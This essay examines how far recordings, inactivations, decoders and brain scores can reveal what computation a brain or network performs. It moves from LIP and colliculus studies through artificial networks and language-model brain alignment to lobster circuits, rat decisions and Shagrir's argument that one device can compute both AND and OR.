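Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which would have weakened the effect and allowed nearby cells to take over sooner. They also suggest that the display in the earlier study may not have encouraged the monkeys to add up evidence over time. This is less convincing, because Katz and colleagues also tried the type of moving dots used in previous research and again found no impairment. The size of the silenced region seems the more likely explanation, although neither study varied it systematically in the same animals.

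The dispute shows why unchanged behavior after inactivating an area is weak evidence that the brain does not use the area's activity. The area may normally contribute to a decision that other areas can make without it. Impaired behavior can mislead too, because silencing one area may disrupt others that depend on its input, even if they do not use the information a decoder finds there.

### From an effect to a function

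Even if LIP contributes to the decision, the bias that Jeurissen and colleagues found does not establish that LIP adds up evidence. The monkeys mainly came to prefer one side, and the effect on their sensitivity was inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues compare this bias to a change in how likely or valuable the monkey takes one option to be. They point out that LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and carries evidence about both options, which could explain why sensitivity mostly survived. But a monkey that paid less attention to one side would show a similar bias.

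To choose between such explanations, one needs a model that predicts different effects for different functions. In a common model of these decisions, the evidence x changes from moment to moment according to

x(t + 1) = x(t) + k·m + noise

Here m is the strength of the motion, positive for leftward and negative for rightward, and k is the animal's sensitivity to it. The animal chooses left when x rises to a threshold A, and right when it falls to −B. Silencing an area could affect several parts of this process:

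| Change in the model | Effect on choices | Effect on response times |
|---|---|---|
| lower k | more errors in both directions | slower when the motion is strong |
| higher A | fewer leftward choices | slower leftward choices |
| delay in moving the eyes to the left | none | slower leftward choices |

*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) uses this type of model to interpret the effects of silencing one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. Fitting the model to the choices and response times gave an estimated 31.9% rise in the threshold for choosing the affected side. This supports the view that the colliculus helps detect when there is enough evidence to end the decision. However, the threshold is a quantity in the model that nobody measured directly, and a different model might explain the same data by a change in something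 else.

Most interventions also do not show which aspect of the activity matters. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* points out that a lesion disrupts the rate, timing and pattern of firing all at once. It recommends experiments that manipulate one aspect and measure its effect on a particular receiver. In one such experiment, van Kerkoerle and others recorded simultaneously from V1 and a later area, V4. Signals from V1 to V4 involved faster rhythms than signals from V4 to V1. Inducing fast rhythms in V1 increased activity in V4, and inducing slow rhythms in V4 increased activity in V1.

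The three-unit system shows why the effects of silencing a unit need to be examined in detail. Silencing the third unit keeps the safe shut. It also changes the function computed by the light's consumer from XOR to OR, if that consumer turns on when its weighted sum exceeds 0.5.

| a | b | Safe, intact | Safe, third unit silenced | Light, intact | Light, third unit silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
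| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the third unit changes the output for only one of the four input pairs in each system, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75% in both. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would correctly conclude that the unit matters equally in both systems, but wouldn't learn how they differ. Without the unit, the safe stays shut when it should open, and the light comes on when it should stay off. Given the wiring, the experimenter could infer from these errors that the unit excites one consumer and inhibits the other.

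Silencing the third unit would still not show whether it multiplies its inputs or produces the same outputs by the other procedure, because the same outputs are lost in either case.

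## What the methods recover from systems whose workings are known

We can easily see where an analysis of the three-unit safe goes wrong because we know its wiring. Nobody knows the brain's wiring that well, so an experimenter who draws the wrong conclusion from a tuning curve or a decoder may never find out. Some researchers have therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on larger artificial systems, where they could check their conclusions against how the system actually works.

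### Bar detectors that work out curvature

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small neural network to infer a surface's curvature from variations in its brightness. The input was an image of a smoothly curved surface, and the output gave the amount and direction of its curvature. A layer of hidden units connected the two. Training adjusted the connections to reduce errors in the output, but nobody specified what the hidden units should respond to.

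Lehky and Sejnowski then mapped which parts of the image excited or inhibited each hidden unit. Many of the maps looked like those of visual cortex cells that physiologists call bar detectors and edge detectors. Someone recording from these units would probably have concluded that the network detected contours, when in fact it was using gradual changes in shading.

The role of each unit became clear only from its projective field, the pattern of its connections to the next layer. Some units helped to signal the direction of the curvature, and others whether the surface bulged outwards or inwards. This closely resembles Papineau's point about consumers, except that in this system one can look up the answer. The experiment adds measuring curvature to the tasks that the tuning of V1 cells would suit, though it is not evidence that they perform it. Few people would have guessed this task from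 the tuning alone.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried a wider range of methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and could record all of them at every moment. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

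| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| remove one transistor at a time | nearly half made no difference, nearly as many stopped all three games, and about a tenth stopped only one or two |
| measure tuning to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen | some transistors had strong tuning |
| average the activity over regions of the chip | rhythms resembling those in brain recordings |
| test whether one region's activity helps to predict another's | apparent influences between regions |
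| summarise all the activity with a few components | some components matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory |

The first two results are the most misleading. No transistor is specific to a game, though a neuroscientist might infer from the first result that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and one game may need that circuit when another does not. A transistor can also be tuned to brightness but have little to do with drawing the picture. The last analysis did better because it picked out the clock and the memory signal, which are real parts of how the chip works. But none of the analyses recovered an engineer's account of the chip, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out a program's instructions.

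Jonas and Kording argue that a method should work on a simple system before anyone trusts it on a complicated one. They accept that a chip is very unlike a brain, which is the usual objection. Engineers designed the chip to run any program, a single clock synchronizes its parts, and losing one transistor often stops it from working. Brains learn, and they usually keep working after losing a neuron.

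That argument is not quite enough, because a method might depend on something that brains have and chips lack. For example, stimulating area MT was informative partly because neurons with similar preferences sit together there. Using games as behaviours also makes the test unnecessarily hard, since no part of the chip specialises in a game. The experiment is good evidence that lesions and tuning curves can suggest specialisation where there is none, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in brains. Trained networks are a fairer test because, like brains, they learn and spread their computations over many similar units.

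### Strong signals and weak signals

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to make two yes-or-no judgments about the same inputs. The easy judgment needed only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required combining them in a highly nonlinear way. After training, the network made both judgments perfectly on new examples.

Lampinen and colleagues examined the last layer before the output. The network made both judgments from this layer in the same way, by taking a weighted sum and applying a threshold. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer's activity, and the hard feature for only around 5%.

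A layer with two units shows how this can happen. Let e and h be the easy and hard features, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose one unit's activity is 3e and the other's is h. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance. But the next layer can recover both features perfectly by dividing the first unit's activity by 3 and leaving the second's unchanged. The size of a signal therefore need not reflect its importance to the output.

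Measuring how much of a region's activity a model explains, one of the remedies Gauthier and Ivanova proposed in 2018, can make an incomplete model look very successful. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, a model that included only the easy feature would explain over half of the activity but miss one of the network's two tasks entirely.

Comparing whole patterns of activity can be misleading too. Lampinen and colleagues compared the representational geometry of networks trained on the easy task, the hard task, or both. The networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other.

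One reason for the imbalance is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more of the activity. Training the hard task first narrowed the gap. Another is that there are several ways to compute a nonlinear function. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, a network could compute XOR in either of these ways:

max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

(a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

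Suppose each formula describes a network with two hidden units, whose activities are the formula's two terms without the factor of 2. In the first network, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden activity. In the second, they produce different activity, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same. The two networks always give the same output, but each discards information that the other keeps, so you cannot fully work out either hidden layer's activity from the other's.

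Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that such analyses are useless. The easy feature did help to cause the network's behaviour, and the networks that looked alike did share a computation, but the analyses gave an incomplete account of what the networks computed. Interventions alone do not solve this, because experimenters usually use the same analyses to choose what to intervene on, and may never test a feature that produces a weak signal. Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising the system's behaviour as fully as possible, so that experimenters notice when the strong signals do not account for some of it. This is much harder for an animal than for a network with two outputs.

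They also give an extreme example in which decoding fails although the computation is orderly. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces the correct result in encrypted form, and the encryption is designed to make the contents hard to recover. There is no reason to think that brains do anything like this, but it shows that a system can compute with information that no simple decoder would find.

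### The same function with different activity

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how far a simple network's internal activity can change without affecting its output. They studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. For an input x, the hidden activity h and the output y are

h = W₁x

y = W₂h

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of connection weights. Now take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activity changes from h to Qh, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ cancels Q:

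W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

Three tiny networks each receive (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog. Network A passes its input through both layers unchanged. Network B is A transformed by a matrix Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1), whose inverse has rows (1, −10) and (0, 10). Network C has the same first layer as A, but its second layer swaps the two outputs.

| Network | Hidden activity for cat | Hidden activity for dog | Cosine similarity of the two | Output for cat | Output for dog |
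|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 0.995 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

A researcher who compared the hidden layers would group A with C rather than with B, even though A and B compute the same function and C computes a different one. A linear decoder fitted to A's hidden layer and applied to B's would label both animals as cats. When Braun and colleagues let a network's weights change at random among solutions with identical outputs, a decoder fitted at the start likewise soon stopped working. They suggest that this could explain representational drift, in which an animal's neural responses to a stimulus change over time while its behaviour stays the same.

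Network B is fragile, however. Its two patterns differ only slightly, so its second layer needs weights of 10 to tell them apart, and small disturbances have large effects. Braun and colleagues prove that if the weights are noisy, and one scales the noise in the two layers suitably, the expected error is a constant plus a multiple of

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

X is the matrix of all the inputs. The first term sums the squared hidden activities, and the second sums the squared weights in the second layer. The total is 2 + 2 = 4 for A and 2.01 + 201, or about 203, for B.

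In networks that make this sum as small as possible, the training data completely determine the similarities between the hidden patterns. Neither noise in the inputs nor the need to perform well on new data has this effect. Since synapses are noisy, brains may well be under pressure to avoid solutions like B. This is probably the best reason to expect neural activity to reflect the structure of a task. But the sum for C is also 4, so robustness to noise would rule out B without helping to distinguish A from C, which requires looking at the second layer.

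Braun and colleagues showed that hidden activity can also change without affecting the output in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. They altered the activity until a plot of the responses to 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the network still gave every training image the same label as before. They had to search for this solution. Ordinary training from small initial weights had produced activity that clearly reflected the digits, so such an extreme mismatch between activity and task should not be typical.

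They also tested linear predictivity, the usual way to compare artificial networks with brains. It measures how well a linear regression predicts one network's activity from another's. On average, it was only slightly higher for networks that computed the same function than for networks that computed different ones, and the type of solution affected it much more.

### Scoring language models against the brain

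The 2018 comparison of brain scans with seven kinds of sentence vector was an early study in what is now a large field. Most newer studies use encoding models instead. Researchers give a language model the text that participants read or heard, then use linear regression to predict the response of each voxel or electrode from the activity of one of the model's layers. The usual "brain score" is the correlation between predicted and actual responses in the test data, divided by a noise ceiling, which is an estimate of the best score possible with such noisy recordings.

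In the most cited of these studies, Schrimpf and others (2021) tested 43 models on three sets of recordings, one of them from Pereira and colleagues. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one set. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to have higher brain scores. Schrimpf and others took these results as evidence that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes" how people understand language.

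The trend across models makes this a better argument than a high score alone. But Antonello and Huth suggest another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* To predict words well, a model has to discover many features of language, and brain activity may vary with these features whether or not the brain is predicting anything. In the earlier notation for sentence vectors, better prediction might simply give a model more of the shared information s.

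### How the test data can give away the answer

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same three sets of recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. One of them, Idan Blank, had also worked on the 2021 study. They found that the results depended heavily on how the earlier researchers had split the data for training and testing.

Schrimpf and others had used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training or test data at random. A sentence could therefore be in the training data while its neighbour from the same passage was in the test data. Brain responses recorded close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can use this similarity to predict the test responses if its inputs show which sentences were neighbours. Contiguous splits avoid the problem by holding out whole passages.

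To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no linguistic information. It gave each passage a pattern of numbers unrelated to those of other passages, and gave neighbouring sentences within a passage similar numbers. With shuffled splits, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better. With contiguous splits, it scored zero because it could not relate a new passage to the old ones.

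GPT2-XL's score also fell with contiguous splits but stayed above zero. In Pereira and colleagues' scans, its early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, but its middle layers did with contiguous ones. The link with next-word prediction disappeared once Hadidi and colleagues left out the simplest models, which give a word the same vector in every context.

They then asked which features of the text explained the remaining fit. If one set of simple features predicts the brain on its own, the share of GPT2-XL's fit that these features account for is

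1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(GPT2-XL)

R² is the proportion of variance a model explains in the test data, and "both" means a regression that includes GPT2-XL and the simple features. The share is 100% if adding GPT2-XL to the simple features does not increase R².

| Recordings | Simple features | Share of GPT2-XL's fit |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, people reading passages | position in the passage, number of words, GloVe vectors | over 85% |
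| electrodes on the brain's surface, people reading sentences | position of the word in the sentence | over 80% |
| fMRI, people listening to stories | time since the start of the story, word rate | nearly 100% |

Position and word rate also explained essentially all of the fit of an untrained GPT2-XL, whose connections were random. Earlier researchers had taken untrained models' good scores as a sign that the design of these networks was itself brain-like.

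The original percentages of explainable variance can also make a model seem to predict more of the recorded signal than it does. In an earlier analysis of the passage-reading data with contiguous splits, Feghhi and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL explained about 3.2% of the total variance in one experiment and 3.7% in the other. Sentence position, sentence length and word vectors explained 2.5% and 4.0%. Much of the remaining variance is noise that no model could predict, but the explained share is still a small basis for a theory of how people understand language.

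A simple feature such as word position may still stand for something interesting in the brain. Hadidi and colleagues point out that activity at many of the electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, which may reflect people building up its meaning. If so, word position would predict the rise without explaining it. Their results therefore show that these recordings cannot distinguish a shared computation from several less interesting explanations, not that the brain was only counting words.

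### Signs of prediction where nothing predicts

Other researchers have looked for prediction more directly, in the brain activity just before a word. In 2022 Goldstein and others reported that they could use the vector for an upcoming word to predict brain activity up to two seconds before the word began. The effect was stronger for words that were easy to guess from the context. One would expect both findings if the brain activates its representation of a word in advance.

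Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, first reproduced these effects in MEG recordings. They then repeated the analysis with the brain activity replaced by data that cannot predict words. One test used fixed vectors for the words people were hearing at each moment, and the other used the audio they heard. Both effects appeared in both tests.

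This happens because neighbouring words are related. If the upcoming word is "Holmes", the previous one was quite likely "Sherlock", so a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock". The sound of "Sherlock" is just as predictable in this way, although an audio recording does not predict upcoming words. Even random vectors worked, as long as a word had the same vector each time it appeared.

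Schönmann and colleagues also tested corrections that were supposed to remove such relations, including leaving out pairs of words that occurred more than once. The effects persisted in the audio, so activity before a word is not the direct evidence of prediction that it seemed to be. The brain may still make predictions. Separate evidence for this comes from people's reading times and their brain responses after a word, which also depend on how predictable the word was.

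### The case for a shared computation now

Defenders of brain scores can fairly say that the worst problems affect a limited group of studies. *Open reviews* (2025), reviewing an earlier version of the critique by Hadidi and colleagues, accepts the criticism of shuffled splits but says the affected results come from "a particular thread of papers". Hadidi and colleagues agree, and found shuffled data in only one of the 28 studies they examined that used other recordings. In studies with longer stories and more data per person, models that predict words better often fit brain recordings better, although the evidence is mixed.

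There is also evidence that the fit is not just a statistical accident. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) found that language models predicted activity in the brain's language regions in speakers of English, Chinese and French, but hardly at all in a network of regions that supports demanding tasks in general. A model trained mainly on Chinese fitted Chinese speakers best, and the same held for English. Slow drifts in the scanner can't easily explain this pattern, but we would expect it if the models and the brain shared features of the particular language.

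One argument that brains and language models share a computation concerns the order of processing. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For each layer of a language model, they found the moment after the start of a word when brain activity best predicted that layer's activity. Deeper layers matched later brain responses. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. Untrained models did not show this pattern, and among models of the same design it grew stronger with size.

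Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and language models share "a similar computational path". Their result is better evidence about procedure than an ordinary brain score, because it depends on how the activity develops over time. Two of the models they compared, BERT and RoBERTa, also use the words that come after a given word, which a listener has not yet heard. These two fitted brain activity about as well as the other models, but the order of their layers matched its timing much less closely. Still, any system that identifies a word first and then works out its meaning in context would go through similar stages, and many different procedures could do this.

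*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still performing well at language modelling. The altered models did worse on other linguistic tests, especially of syntax and meaning, and the paper concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A more cautious conclusion is that the training removed features related to syntax and meaning that also vary with brain activity. The experiment counts somewhat against the original claim from 2021, because if a model can keep predicting words well while its fit to the brain gets worse, the fit is not simply a result of predicting words.

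In the strictest recent test, no result required the explanation that language models and brains share a computation. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required a model's features to predict brain activity better than controls such as random features and the model's own features shifted in time. Model features beat a baseline of simple features in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none of these did they also beat the best of the stricter controls. The test also set requirements for the pattern of fit across brain regions, the effect of removing particular information from the model, and the reliability of the recordings, and none of the 146 final results met them all.

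Jia also applied parts of the test to brain recordings themselves, to check whether anything could pass a test this strict. In one dataset, the pattern from one recording session matched the pattern from another well enough to pass. In a second dataset, comparisons between different people's brains did not pass overall, so a language model's failure on that dataset is not very informative.

The stronger claims still circulate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review from September, repeats that the best models explain close to 100% of the explainable variance, and lists next-word prediction among the computations they share with brains. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) had claimed only "at least some correspondence" between the representations in models and brains, which fits the evidence much better.

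Even a genuine score of 100% would not establish which computation the brain performs. Researchers often set the noise ceiling by how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two brains might compute the same difficult feature in ways that do not translate into each other, as the two networks for XOR do. Neither brain's activity would then predict that part of the other's, so researchers would count it as noise, and a model could reach the ceiling without computing the feature.

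## Would a complete account of the mechanism settle the computation?

Researchers who compare language models with brains try to infer a computation from activity alone. A neuroscientist who knew exactly which circuit produced some activity, and which circuit responded to it, would be in a much better position. But the circuit that produced the activity is hard to identify, because different circuits can produce the same activity. Even a complete account of the mechanism might not settle what the brain computes. Some philosophers argue that a single device can carry out two computations at once, so all the physical facts would still be consistent with more than one answer. They call this the indeterminacy of computation.

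### Twenty million lobster circuits

The lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons, produces a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire in bursts, one after another. Biologists know which of these neurons connect to which, and the rhythm is easy to recognise, so the circuit is useful for studying how much a circuit's output reveals about its parts.

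Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced the circuit to three model neurons, a pacemaker and two followers, joined by seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of one follower and six of the other. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. This gave

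5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

different circuits, and they simulated all of them.

They judged the results against recordings from 99 lobsters. A simulated rhythm counted as pyloric if 15 of its features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of the 20 million circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed, and they included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses appeared in them at every strength tested, including zero, so some working circuits lacked a connection that others had. The seventh, from the first follower to the second, was almost always weak or absent. It is also weak in real lobsters, so something about the circuit could be inferred from the rhythm.

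The variety remains under stricter criteria. Prinz and colleagues picked three of the successful circuits and, for each, collected all the others that matched it to within 10% on all 15 features. Each group contained between 207 and 633 circuits, and most of the synapses still ranged in strength from zero to the maximum. Circuits with identical synapses also produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed, so the synapses alone do not determine the rhythm.

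Real lobsters might vary less than the models. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulations can show how nervous systems are built. Still, later models are consistent with the original result. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), model circuits with closely matched timing spanned more than 94% of the allowed range on seven of 15 parameters. More simulations can't fully answer that objection, but Prinz and colleagues also cite measurements from real animals, in which the density of ion channels in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between individuals.

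Further experiments can distinguish circuits that look the same. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* cites work on rhythmic networks in which injecting current shifted the neurons' timing, and the shifts revealed how strongly the neurons were connected. Prinz and colleagues suggest also testing circuits against the other patterns the ganglion produces in response to chemicals called neuromodulators, since a circuit that reproduces the normal rhythm may not reproduce these.

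The circuits might also be performing the same computation. In many of them, the pacemaker probably inhibits both followers, which then fire on the rebound. In Marr's terms, these circuits would be different physical realisations of one procedure. A better test of whether brains differ in procedure would use a task that animals could solve in several ways.

### Rats that ignore a sound in different ways

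Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats on such a task. Each trial began with a cue for one of two rules. The rat then heard 1.3 seconds of very short tones, about 40 per second, each from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. Under the location rule, it had to turn towards the side that played more tones. Under the pitch rule, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The same sounds could require opposite responses under the two rules.

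Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. The activity of all the neurons at one moment is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. During the tones, the point's position along one line in this space, the choice axis, predicted which way the rat would turn. Each tone pushes the point in some direction, and the activity then settles back onto the line. If the dynamics are roughly linear, the final movement along the line is

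s · i

where i is the push and s, the selection vector, summarises how the local circuit converts pushes in different directions into movement along the choice axis. To follow the rules, a rat needs s · i to be larger for a feature when it is relevant than when it is not. There are three ways to achieve this, and any solution is a mixture of them.

A simple example needs only two dimensions. The first number in each pair is the position along the choice axis, and the second is the position along another direction, in which activity decays.

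| What changes with the rule | i · s for a relevant tone | i · s for an irrelevant tone | Difference along the choice axis at first | Difference after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the push, along the choice axis | (1, 1) · (1, 0) = 1 | (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the push, in the other direction | (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1 | (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the local circuit's dynamics | (0, 1) · (1, 1) = 1 | (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0 | 0 | 1 |

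All three systems count relevant tones and ignore irrelevant ones, but they may do so in different places. A change in the dynamics must occur in the region that makes the decision, whereas if the push changes, the rule may already have taken effect in the sensory areas or on the way from them.

Earlier researchers had given macaques a similar task with moving coloured dots and trained artificial networks to do it. The networks relied on changes in dynamics and their activity resembled the monkeys', so the researchers proposed that the brain uses the same solution. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and found that most of them also relied on changes in dynamics. But they then designed networks to use other mixtures, and these performed the task just as well. The designed networks' activity, averaged over trials of the same kind, also resembled the recordings from both species. The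 resemblance between trained networks and monkeys was weak evidence about how the monkeys did the task, because networks using any of the solutions would have shown it.

The effect of a single tone was more informative. Because the tones came at random but known times, Pagan and colleagues could estimate how the difference between the effects of relevant and irrelevant tones developed along the choice axis. The difference appeared at once in some cases and grew slowly in others. This time course varied between rats, and even between location and pitch in the same rat.

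This led to a prediction about behaviour. If the difference grows slowly, a tone heard just before the decision has no time to be treated differently under the two rules, so the rule should matter less for late tones than for early ones. If the difference appears at once, the rule should matter equally throughout. Across the seven rats and two features, the neural and behavioural slopes were correlated at −0.73, with the sign the theory predicted. Pagan and colleagues used tones from the first half of each trial for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one, so the same tones could not have produced both results. Fourteen data points are not many, but this is good evidence that the rats differed in procedure, so an average across them might not describe any single rat.

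The method distinguishes fast solutions from slow ones, but it can't distinguish between the two slow solutions in the table. That would require estimating the selection vector under each rule, which Pagan and colleagues think larger simultaneous recordings may make possible. They also silenced the frontal region in three rats and found that the task required it. All three solutions predict this result, so it doesn't favor any of them.

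### One device, two logic functions

The problems with lobsters and rats are practical, since more detailed measurements could solve them. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), the philosopher Oron Shagrir imagines a device for which more measurements of the device itself would not settle what it computes. It has two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6 volts) or high (7 to 10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

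To describe the device as a logic gate, one has to decide which voltages count as 1. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so there are six cases:

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
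| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The device computes AND under the first scheme and OR under the second. Both descriptions are accurate and complete. Larger machines can have the same ambiguity. Shagrir combines this device with a similar one to make a circuit that adds two binary digits under one scheme and consists of two OR gates under the other.

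This ambiguity is more limited than an older one raised by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. They argued that almost any complicated object computes almost anything if we can label its states however we like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms by three degrees in the morning sun, one degree at a time. If we label its four successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to switch between two states like a simple circuit.

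There are good reasons to reject that description. The sun causes the rock's next "state", not the rock's current temperature, and the rock would cool in the evening. Anderson and Piccinini proposed a stricter test in 2024, which the encyclopedia also describes. Under this test, knowing the physical state should not let us predict more about the computation than knowing its label does. The rock fails because we can tell from its exact temperature how far through the sequence it is. Shagrir's device seems to pass under both labeling schemes. If only high counts as 1, for example, learning that an input is middle rather than low doesn't help us predict whether the output will be 1. So even strict standards for what counts as computing can leave open whether the device computes AND or OR.

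### Content, function or mathematics

Shagrir argues that the content of a device's states determines which function it computes. When we classify a machine by what it computes, we sometimes count only one of the functions it could be said to compute, and which one we count depends on its task. Something other than the device's voltages must therefore determine the function, because the voltages are the same on both schemes. Suppose that low output represents apples and high output represents oranges. The device computes OR if middle output also represents oranges, and AND if middle output represents apples.

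Some changes of content, however, leave the computation the same. If the outputs represented green and red instead of apples and oranges, the device would still compute the same function. For Shagrir, the computation depends on which voltages share a content and which differ in content.

Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, argues instead that functional properties determine the computation, and that a mechanistic explanation can specify those properties without mentioning content. Specifying them may require looking beyond the device to the larger mechanism that contains it. Suppose the output controls a robot arm that moves only when the output is high. Low and middle outputs then have the same effect, so the device computes AND.

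Shagrir replies that the arm may have the same ambiguity as the device. Suppose the arm stays still when the device's output is low, moves a little when the output is medium, and moves a lot when the output is high. We then have to decide whether a small movement counts as moving. Looking beyond the arm to its effects on the environment may not help, because a large movement might reach every apple and a small one only some of them.

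Shagrir also describes a case in which content and function seem to conflict. Middle and high output both represent oranges, but only high output moves the arm. Shagrir says we need OR to explain how the device sorts fruit, even though AND explains the movement. Whether the example works depends on which theory of content is correct. Dretske could allow it if middle output had acquired the function of indicating oranges. On Papineau's theory, middle output can represent oranges only if some consumer responds to it in a way that suits oranges, and the arm does not. A critic who accepts Papineau's theory can ask Shagrir to identify a consumer that does.

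For Frances Egan, a computational theory specifies a mathematical function, such as integration. She treats what the states represent in the outside world as a gloss, separate from the computation, that helps us relate the function to what the animal is doing. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a response to her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Shagrir asks how she would choose between two mathematical functions that fit one device equally well.

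His example is an ordinary gate with two voltage levels, whose output is high if either input is high. Suppose that pressing each of two touch sensors raises its input, and high output moves an arm. The arm then moves if either sensor is pressed, which is OR. Now suppose that the gate stays the same, but pressing a sensor lowers its input and low output moves the arm. The output is low only if both inputs are low, so the arm moves only when both sensors are pressed, which is AND.

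In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference is causal, not semantic, and that the gate's computation is fully determined once we specify how it responds to each voltage and which voltages it receives. She is right that the wiring explains the movements. But some of that wiring is outside the gate, which fits poorly with her preference, in *In defense of narrow mindedness*, for classifying computational states without reference to the environment. The gate's responses to voltages do not favour OR over AND, so if she relies only on them, the choice of a mathematical function starts to look like a gloss too. If she includes the wiring, her answer is close to Piccinini's.

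Another response is not to choose between AND and OR. Curtis-Trudel's *The Determinacy of Computation* (2022) argues that a system has a unique computational identity once we fix a scheme for labelling its states, and that different schemes yield different computations. This resembles Papineau's view in 2003 that the frog's signal has a different content relative to each of the systems it serves. One could also say that Shagrir's device really computes a three-valued function, and that AND and OR are simplifications of it. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo defends this proposal, but Shagrir objects that it makes computations too hard to share. Two sensors might do the same job by computing AND, but if one of them also distinguished a third voltage, they would not count as performing the same computation. Physical devices nearly always differ in some such way. This is a serious problem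 for neuroscience, because no two neurons have exactly the same response properties, and researchers want to say that different animals sometimes perform the same computation.

### Does the consumer's response decide?

For many devices, the consumer provides a simpler solution. If the output goes to a switch that turns on above 6.5 volts, low and middle outputs have the same effect, and the switch turns on only if both inputs are high. A switch that turns on above 3.5 volts would instead stay off only if both inputs are low. The consumer therefore groups the inputs as well as the outputs. With the first switch, it never matters whether an input is low or middle, and with the second, it never matters whether an input is middle or high.

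An experimenter can find the threshold without knowing what anything represents, by holding the output at 5 volts and seeing whether the switch turns on. If the device feeds both switches, it contributes to AND in one and OR in the other. There is then no single answer to which it really computes, even though no fact about the system is missing.

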